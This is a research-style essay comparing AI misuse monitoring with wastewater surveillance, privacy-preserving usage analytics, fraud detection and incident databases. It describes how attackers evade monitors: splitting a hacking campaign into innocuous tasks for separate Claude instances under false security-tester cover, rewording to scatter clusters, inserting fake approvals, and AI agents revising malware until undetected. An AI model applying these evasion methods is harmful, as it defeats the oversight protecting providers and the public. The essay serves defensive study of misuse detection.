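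Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to a team at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Doubling the minimum would also double the size of the smallest pattern outside researchers could expect to see.

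Minimum counts can also leak information. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show "low" frustration and 29% show "medium". Even if the company suppresses the "high" category for being too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that its layered protections can leak private information. They argue for formal guarantees instead.

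### Formal guarantees and what they cost

The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Analysts achieve it by adding random noise. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

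Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system like Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise when forming the clusters, measuring their size and counting the keywords in each. A model then writes the descriptions from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names.

Stronger privacy protection reduces the detail in the results. As the researchers tightened the privacy setting on a public set of conversations, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The share of topics captured, relative to a version without formal privacy, fell from 72% to 8%. Even at the strictest setting, the separate values of ε add up to about 5, so one conversation could in principle make a result roughly 150 times as likely.

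*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a test of whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simpler system, where 0.5 is random guessing. The difference is small, though a better attack might widen it. Urania protects single conversations, so someone with hundreds of them gets weaker protection.

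Differential privacy quantifies the conflict between protecting users' privacy and finding a rare misuser. Suppose the guarantee covers everything a user does, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. If a published report has a 1% chance of containing a certain warning without a particular misuser in the data, it has at most a 2.7% chance with that person included. No further analysis of the report can get around this limit. For ten accounts acting together, the maximum ratio between the two probabilities rises to e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out detecting them. Aggregate monitoring with strong privacy could still reveal a large spam network, but by design it can't reliably reveal one person.

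### Mixing in a sewer and mixing by choice

Sewage mixes before anyone collects a sample, so officials who later want to find the source can't separate one person's waste from the rest. They have to take new samples upstream, as the Wisconsin researchers did, and may still not find the person.

Conversations in a provider's logs stay attached to accounts, and the provider chooses whether to aggregate them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that staff can't see raw conversations when they use Clio for research, but results from the safety version can be linked to individual accounts. The company can therefore use much the same software to produce an anonymous summary or a list of suspicious accounts. It could also reanalyse last month's conversations under different rules, if it still has them.

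This helps stop misuse, because the provider can investigate and ban the accounts behind a cluster. But users' anonymity then depends on the company's policies and access controls, and on whether a court or government can make it hand over the records. Health officials who test a large city's sewage can promise residents anonymity more credibly, because they never had the names.

Google has built a system that is closer to wastewater surveillance. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google uses the system for Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. The phones of users who have opted in encrypt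 some transcripts and specify which processing steps may decrypt them. Inside the sealed area, a model sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy totals come out, with ε = 1 for each user. Even a question designed to single out one person would not reveal that person's answer. Outsiders can check the published code, although Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

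The method suits Recorder because the transcripts start on people's phones. An ordinary chatbot provider has to receive the conversation on its own servers to answer it, so sealing a copy for analysis protects users only if the provider does not also keep readable logs. Deleting those logs would give users roughly the anonymity of wastewater sampling, but the provider could no longer trace a suspicious cluster to the people behind it.

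## Detecting misuse spread across many accounts

A provider that keeps readable logs can compare activity across accounts. Some misuse looks harmless in each conversation and becomes recognisable only when someone connects several of them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It divided the work into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies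 and were testing defences.

Accounts of the detection differ slightly. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic attributes the first alarm to the sustained activity of the attack, which peaked at several requests a second. Both may be true, since the volume could have drawn attention before investigators spent ten days working out the campaign's full extent and banning accounts as they found them. It is unclear whether a slower campaign, divided in the same way, would have set off an alarm.

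Fraud can be just as hard to detect from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a network of fake dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks, playing people who did not exist, while customers paid to keep chatting. The harm came from not telling customers that these people were invented, but the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, so a monitor reading one exchange would have had little reason to object.

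### Adding up weak signals

A conversation from an attack divided across accounts may still look slightly odd. Suppose 40% of such conversations get a moderately high suspicion score, compared with 5% of harmless ones. One such score means little, because harmless conversations are so much more common. But in a group of 20 conversations about similar work, the chance that five or more get such a score is about 0.3% if all 20 are harmless and about 95% if all 20 belong to an attack.

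This assumes the scores are independent, which is optimistic. Twenty students on the same security course could all look slightly suspicious for the same reason. It also assumes the group contains few harmless conversations. If the 20 attack conversations are grouped with 980 harmless ones, the expected number of moderately high scores is 57, compared with 50 for 1,000 harmless conversations. That difference is about one standard deviation, so ordinary variation could easily hide it. A few infections in a large sewershed are hard to detect for much the same reason.

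Brown and colleagues built a monitor that adds up weak signals while users are still waiting for a reply. It has four steps:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Software converts the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. The conversation joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
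3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the software adds up the highest scores. For example, five conversations scoring 0.5 would give a total of 2.5, more than any single conversation could reach.
4. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the conversations are suspicious, a language model reads the evidence from the cluster and decides whether to refuse the new request. It also does this if the request is suspicious by itself but not bad enough to refuse immediately.

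Clio also groups similar conversations, but it sorts a whole batch after the conversations have taken place. Repeating that for every request would be far too slow. Comparing a new request with 10,000 cluster centres takes about a hundredth of the work of comparing it with a million earlier conversations. The slow final step is also rare, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

### How many campaigns the monitor caught

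To test the monitor, the researchers created attacks from security exercises, split each attack across separate conversations, and hid those conversations among records of AI agents doing ordinary programming and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the harmful requests in it, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

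| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Reads across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Reads across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor did better than the standard one at both ratios and caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, although the two comparisons in the table are too similar to show this.

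At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly flag 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. In the test with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a typical run had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The monitor would wrongly flag about 400 of the harmless ones, so even if it caught all 272 harmful conversations, only about 40% of its flags would be correct.

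Real misuse is probably much rarer than this. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the world but not in benchmarks designed to study it. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a million harmless conversations would come with about 10 harmful ones. At most 10 of roughly 14,710 flags would then be correct, or fewer than one in 1,000. The base-rate problem is therefore the same as for a detector that reads one conversation at a time.

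A flag in this system leads to a refusal, which does less damage than a ban. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in almost 1.5 million of them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* warns that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. A large provider would need a much stricter threshold, and the published results don't show how many campaigns the monitor would still catch.

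The harmless traffic in the test may also have been unusually easy to distinguish from misuse. It came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks, whereas a real service has customers whose job is to test security. According to the instructions for the model that reads across accounts, its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Detecting a campaign doesn't necessarily stop it, because an attacker who is refused once can rephrase the request or use another account. Detection can also come too late. An alarm raised after someone has stolen a database can help an investigation but can't recover the data. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, some of which contained a harmful task divided into steps within one conversation. The best monitors usually scored the harmful transcripts higher than the harmless ones, but all of them were poor at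 raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

Both monitors that Brown and colleagues compared used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer models could probably do better. In a different test, of misuse visible in one conversation, the monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of conversation when set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. A text monitor based on a larger model caught 72.7%. A better monitor would improve the first step of a system that reads across accounts, but it would still miss evidence that exists only in other conversations.

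### Two months of attempts to get past it

Brown and colleagues also asked six people to attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The six made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see how the monitor worked, what score it gave each request and which cluster it chose, so they knew far more than most real attackers would.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack across several nearby clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. They responded by comparing each request with several related clusters, removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious evidence.

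Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to get past the safeguards reused variants of the same prompt, even after changing user names. The monitor flagged more requests when related activity built up in other sessions, but more text within one long conversation helped only at first. This suggests that even someone acting alone can leave a pattern across accounts if they try repeatedly.

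The testers also tried to mislead the model that reads across accounts, for instance by inserting fake approvals into the conversations. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Brown and colleagues conclude that their method helps but does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Measuring the disturbance before looking at accounts

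A different approach is to check first whether something unusual has happened, and only then identify which accounts were involved. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) develops this approach for online reviews and tests it on historical data from Amazon.

For each product and period, their software uses the number of ratings and the share at each star level, but not who posted them. It measures how far this distribution is from the product's usual one with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move times the number of stars they would have to move. If 10% of ratings have shifted from three stars to five, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

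Small samples always differ somewhat from the usual pattern, so the software subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce on average. If that is 0.05, the evidence for this period is 0.15. The software fixes this number before it looks at any account. Each account's score is then

S = Σ aₜ × dₜ

where aₜ is the number of ratings the account posted in period t and dₜ is the evidence for that period. An account that posted once in each of ten such periods would score 1.5. An equally active account that posted in ten ordinary periods would score close to zero, because the positive and negative values tend to cancel out. Being active is therefore not suspicious in itself.

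The researchers added artificial manipulation to the Amazon data and held it constant while varying how often each account took part. The score did no better than chance at ranking manipulating accounts above ordinary ones when accounts took part least often, but it ranked a random manipulating account above an ordinary one about 80% of the time when they took part most often. Among accounts with identical activity, the figure was 74%, while counting ratings did no better than chance.

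An AI provider could try something similar by comparing the mix of requests in each hour with the usual mix, then checking which accounts repeatedly appear in unusual hours. Nobody has shown that this works on AI logs. The method would at least stop investigators from defining "unusual" to fit an account they already suspected. An auditor could also check the hourly comparison without seeing any names.

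Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts from their claims, and they stress that unusual aggregate data don't prove coordination or intent. An attacker with 20 conversations would also hardly change the mix of requests on a large service.

### Mass copying of a model's outputs

Large campaigns are easier to see in aggregate, and the best-documented ones involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling its models through fake accounts, partly because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. This misuse is unusual because the direct victim is Anthropic's business, but it shows clearly how harmless-looking requests can form a pattern.

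Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Many legitimate customers might write this, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability. Accounts that Anthropic linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies.

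Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven companies. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A limit on each account's usage might catch that, but accounts in other campaigns averaged far fewer requests. Xiaomi sent 400,000 requests from about 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 a day per account. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or about six a day per account. A busy programmer could easily exceed these averages, though some of the accounts may have carried much more than the average.

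Researchers have proposed looking for such campaigns in a whole window of traffic instead of account by account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares the mixture of requests in a window with earlier, harmless traffic, including when the copying is spread across several users and diluted by ordinary requests. Such a window is probably the closest AI equivalent of a pooled sewage sample. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies groups that make up as little as 0.5% of accounts, and notes that most deployed defences still analyse one account at a time. It also describes harmless coordination as a known source of error. For example, a company that gives all its staff the same prompt template could look like a copying campaign.

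The accusations are difficult for outsiders to check. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and said the allegations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Tian's argument doesn't address whether the accounts were fake, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and holds most of the evidence.

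Anthropic's estimates have also changed. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June the company told US senators Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The September total is five times as large and covers a different, partly overlapping period. Some of the increase may be new activity, and some may be older activity that investigators had not yet connected to Alibaba. Even a company with complete logs must decide which accounts belong to a campaign before it can measure the campaign's size.

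### Traceable signals and targets that respond

Unlike a sewage sample, an unusual cluster of conversations can be traced to specific accounts, but an account does not always identify the person who sent the requests. Many of the accounts in the distillation campaigns belonged to resellers that mixed traffic from different customers, and some resellers used access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded requests from people who believed they were using Moonshot's own model. Their requests, some of which contained sensitive information, appeared in the logs of a company they had not knowingly contacted.

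Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts instead of banning the accounts one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

The other main difference from sewage is that the people behind an AI signal respond to enforcement. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards interfered with the copying, and switched to two models it considered less well protected, one of them from another American company. To someone who saw only Fable's logs, Zhipu would have appeared to stop copying altogether.

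AI can also speed up this adaptation. The September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents modified the malware and tried again until it escaped detection. A fixed list of warning signs may therefore go out of date much sooner.

Viruses change too, and a mutation caused Wisconsin's sewage test to miss measles. But evading a sewage test gives a virus almost no advantage, so there is little reason to expect evolution to favour such mutations. Misusers do benefit from evading a monitor, because they keep access to the model while those it catches lose their accounts. Over time, the remaining misuse will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

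This makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose there are 2,000 misuse campaigns a month and a provider detects half of them. If the attackers adapt and the provider's detection rate falls to a quarter, it will detect 500 campaigns instead of 1,000. The provider might think that misuse has halved when it hasn't changed.

### Fraud monitoring as a rival model

Because of these differences, AI companies may learn more from banks than from sewage laboratories. Shah and colleagues list four fields with relatively mature methods for detecting misuse: cybersecurity, content moderation, financial crime prevention, and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Disease surveillance is not among them. In all four, someone tries to get a forbidden action past a monitor, and the response usually concerns a particular account, post or order.

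Banking offers a close parallel. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began dividing their money into smaller amounts. Legislators then made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. Banks must also verify their customers' identities and examine riskier customers more closely. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI companies could do the same for people who want access to a model's more dangerous abilities.

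Research on financial crime also deals with targets that adapt. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) describes a simulation in which a launderer sees which accounts a regulator freezes and works out the detection threshold. Against a fixed threshold, the launderer divided large transactions by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency by about a third. Against a policy that put more value on early detection, the factor was only 1.2 and the frequency hardly fell. Real criminals may behave differently from the simulated launderer. Epidemiologists who test sewage don't need to model a target that learns how it is being detected and adapts.

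*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) estimates that fraud rings change their methods within days or weeks, and recommends frequent recalibration. In one test, a slightly stricter threshold for avoiding false alarms raised the average time to notice a change from 18 batches of transactions to 35. With an even stricter threshold, the detector missed one change in five. An AI provider deciding when to investigate a cluster faces the same kind of tradeoff between false alarms and late or missed detection.

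Investigators' limited time is another shared problem. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calls their capacity the binding constraint, because a system that produces more alerts than they can review is unusable, however accurate it looks in tests. The paper says that an alert must describe observable behaviour, such as a sixfold jump in transfers within an hour, followed by payments to seven new recipients. At an AI company, an alert such as "40 accounts with the same payment card sent versions of one prompt" would be easier for investigators to check, and for users to appeal against, than a suspicion score of 0.87.

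*TRACK* (2026) describes a system that uses scores to rank suspicious bank accounts. The paper recommends using the scores only to decide what an analyst should examine, not as proof of wrongdoing. It also warns that publishing detailed detection methods can help criminals evade them.

Fraud monitoring also has weaknesses. Customers often notice and complain when their cards are stolen, so the bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. Money laundering, like much AI misuse, has no such customer to report it. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that laundering is very rare, confirmed cases are scarce, and the suspicious activity reports that banks file often contain unverified suspicions. A detector trained on these reports may only learn to repeat investigators' existing assumptions. Privacy rules also limit what banks can tell each other, so a launderer who uses several banks may look ordinary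 to each of them.

A bank also can't learn how much laundering it has missed by following alerts. Public health is a more useful model here because health agencies try to estimate the infections that doctors never report. An AI company could use fraud-monitoring methods to find and stop campaigns, and random samples of unflagged traffic to estimate what it misses. For attacks split across accounts, reviewers would have to sample groups of related conversations, because a reviewer reading one conversation at a time would miss the same pattern that the detector missed.

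## Counting known cases: banned accounts and AI incident records

Without samples of unflagged traffic, the public evidence on AI misuse consists mostly of known cases: accounts that a provider has banned and incidents that reached the news. Epidemiologists call a description of known patients a case series. It can show what a disease looks like and sometimes gives the first warning of a new one, but it can't show how common the disease is because it has no denominator.

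### 832 accounts banned for hacking

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. Anthropic banned others for the same reason, but the study includes only those with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This selection probably favours users who were active long enough to leave plenty of evidence.

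Of the 832 accounts in the study, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network the user has already broken into. The median account used 16 different techniques.

Some of the figures are hard to interpret without a denominator. For example, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. If 80% of all Anthropic's users used Claude Code, the product would have no association with hacking. If only 20% did, its users would be 16 times as likely as other users to appear in the study.

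Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user seems and how the account avoids detection. Claude itself grades the skill.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and which product the user chose. Claude Code and direct programming access score highest.
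- Impact (up to 30 points) combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. This score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

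The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI. They point out that requests for help with finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

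### How much of the rise could come from better detection

Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk hackers use Claude in each half of the year. In both halves, Anthropic catches and documents 200 of the low-risk ones. It catches 100 of the higher-risk ones in the first half and, with better tools, 255 in the second. The higher-risk share of known cases rises from 33% to 56%, although the hackers haven't changed.

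Better detection alone could explain the whole rise if Anthropic's detection of higher-risk accounts had improved about 2.5-fold relative to its detection of low-risk ones. If the relative improvement was only 1.5-fold, the true ratio of higher-risk to low-risk hackers still rose about 1.7-fold. A 2.5-fold improvement in six months is large. But Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign almost exactly halfway through the study, and it had good reason to search harder for similar activity afterwards.

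The scoring method adds to the uncertainty because Anthropic's classifiers help find the accounts and also supply part of the impact score. A change in the classifiers could affect which accounts enter the study and how risky they look. The most common techniques hardly changed during the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score, but 54 accounts are probably too few to explain the rise. Some of the shift may well be real, but these data can't show how much.

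The study also concludes that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing. That may be true, but a selected subset of banned accounts can't establish it.

The next study will be even harder to compare with this one, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users. The company could largely solve this by running its March 2025 detection rules on later traffic and counting only the accounts those rules catch.

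### Ban counts in the millions

Total ban counts cover far more accounts but give less detail about each. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026), a more than 16-fold increase in a year.

The 16-fold rise in bans doesn't show that misuse grew 16-fold, because the counts include every kind of violation, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company also doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside the counts, and one operator can open thousands of accounts. Banning a single network of 25,000 fake accounts, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026, would add 30 times as many bans as there are accounts in the hacking study.

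The figures on appeals have a similar weakness. In the second half of 2025, 52,000 banned users appealed and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of appeals and 0.12% of all bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were mistaken, because more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal, and some of them may have been innocent people who opened an account with another company instead.

One published figure does have a denominator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Because this is a share of revenue rather than of users, a few very large customers could account for most of it.

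Anthropic's reports on individual cases are even more selective. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. They can show what attackers are able to do, much as a doctor's report of one unusual infection can show what a disease is able to do, but counting them would not show how common misuse is.

### Epidemic methods applied to news reports

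Incident databases have the same problem. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for it in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mostly from news articles. They borrowed three methods from epidemiology to separate real changes in risk from changes in use and reporting.

The first is an exposure offset, which adjusts for the amount of use. In simplified form, their model for deepfakes is

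log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × media attention + log(exposure)

The model estimates a, b and c from the data but fixes the coefficient of log(exposure) at 1. The expected number of incidents therefore doubles when exposure doubles, and only a departure from this proportion counts as a change in risk.

They also corrected for reporting delay. Counts for recent months are always too low because some reports haven't arrived yet. If the database has 10 incidents from last month, and past delays suggest that only half have been reported so far, the corrected figure is 20. The average delay was 170 days for driverless car incidents. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, but the correction could still multiply the latest month's count by as much as five.

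Software then assigned each month to one of six phases, including "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and unmitigated". The phase depended on how far the number of incidents was from its long-run average and whether that number was rising. A separate algorithm searched for changepoints, dates when the average level shifts. It added a changepoint only if the improvement in fit exceeded a fixed penalty, so a lower penalty would produce more changepoints.

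### Driverless cars, where the state also counts

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days and to report the miles they drive, which gave the researchers an independent record. They assigned phases to the same months twice, once from the news-based database and once from the state's collision reports, and the two assignments agreed in 15.3% of months.

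Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was 9.7%, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the news reports contained almost no information about the phase in the state's data.

The result partly reflects how few collisions become news. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the state had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. Even in the other 39, the phases matched only 13 times. (The paper counts 85 months, although the dates it gives span only 74.) The mileage data covered only four years, so both records were mostly counts of events. The comparison therefore shows that news reports miss changes in the number of collisions,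 but it doesn't test whether they reveal changes in the danger per mile.

News reports can be misleading. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The incident database showed a small increase over the same period, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage. An official who relied on the database might have thought the danger was growing.

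The researchers then tried reading the incident reports without the state's data. They removed incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervisors, and saw that nearly all the remaining activity was in California. They assumed that companies don't make their cars less safe over time, so that incidents mainly depend on miles driven, and looked for events that would change the mileage. They found three: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its exit after October 2023. According to the paper, two of these correspond to the most important shifts in the state's data.

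Abraham and colleagues say that expert reading recovered boundaries that the statistics missed, but the evidence is thin. The closest changepoints in the state's data came about six months before Cruise's arrival and two months before its exit. The readers were the researchers themselves, and they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe the cars were. Still, the exercise suggests that a few well-understood reports can be more useful than a monthly count, because someone who knows that a company has left the market won't mistake a burst of articles about it for a burst of crashes.

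### Deepfakes, where nobody counts

No official record of deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) exists for comparison. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of "stars" programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of media attention.

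The algorithm found two changepoints, but only one, in March 2022, changed the phase. The database gained fewer than one deepfake incident a month before then and an average of 6.5 a month afterwards. The adjusted risk stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so the adjustment seems to have revealed the change about a year earlier.

The existence of a change seems well supported, but its date depends on the algorithm's penalty setting. With a lower penalty, the algorithm divides the same data into five periods, and the high-risk period starts in January 2023. In that version, risk also returns almost to its average after February 2025, even though the database was gaining 13 incidents a month, because the tools had gained so many stars. Stars are a weak denominator because they measure how many programmers like a tool, not how many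 people use it to deceive someone. One popular app could multiply the number of deepfakes without adding any stars.

Interpreting the result again required knowledge of the field. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced deepfakes in a lasting way. They also note that regulators could call the few companies that ran driverless cars, whereas thousands of anonymous people had already copied the deepfake tools.

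### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that doesn't rely on a long series of incident reports. An analyst precisely defines the harm and the opportunity for it (the exposure), then estimates both for two periods from any available source. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst has to answer "unclassifiable".

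The paper's main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
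| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | fell by almost half |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation, so the method classifies the problem as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data, and the direction of the trend is more believable than the totals. They use OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning for every chatbot and both years, so the threefold rise in exposure comes entirely from growth in the number of users. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose for being challenging. Chatbots probably do better in ordinary conversations, so the true number of harmful responses may be well below 4 million.

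Incident databases would have been little help here. For the same question, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries covered large groups of people or chatbots. One of those two entries was based on a statement by OpenAI.

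### Why reporting bias doesn't always cancel out

An incident has to pass six stages before it enters a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and tell a reporter or other outsider. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

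Some kinds of incident are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an American user to reach the incident records easily, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.

They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database captures 2% of incidents in both years and its count doubles, the actual number of incidents has doubled too. This holds only if the captured share stays the same, and in the study of banned hackers, the worry is that this share may have changed.

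Deliberate harm is especially difficult to count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, using Verizon's annual data breach reports. Recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in which organisations gave Verizon data. No source gave the number of attempted attacks, because attackers don't announce them and companies rarely report the ones that fail. The researchers therefore answered "unclassifiable", which seems right.

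### Denominators that providers could publish

The self-harm estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published a rate. Providers could publish rates for misuse too, and they already have most of the data they would need.

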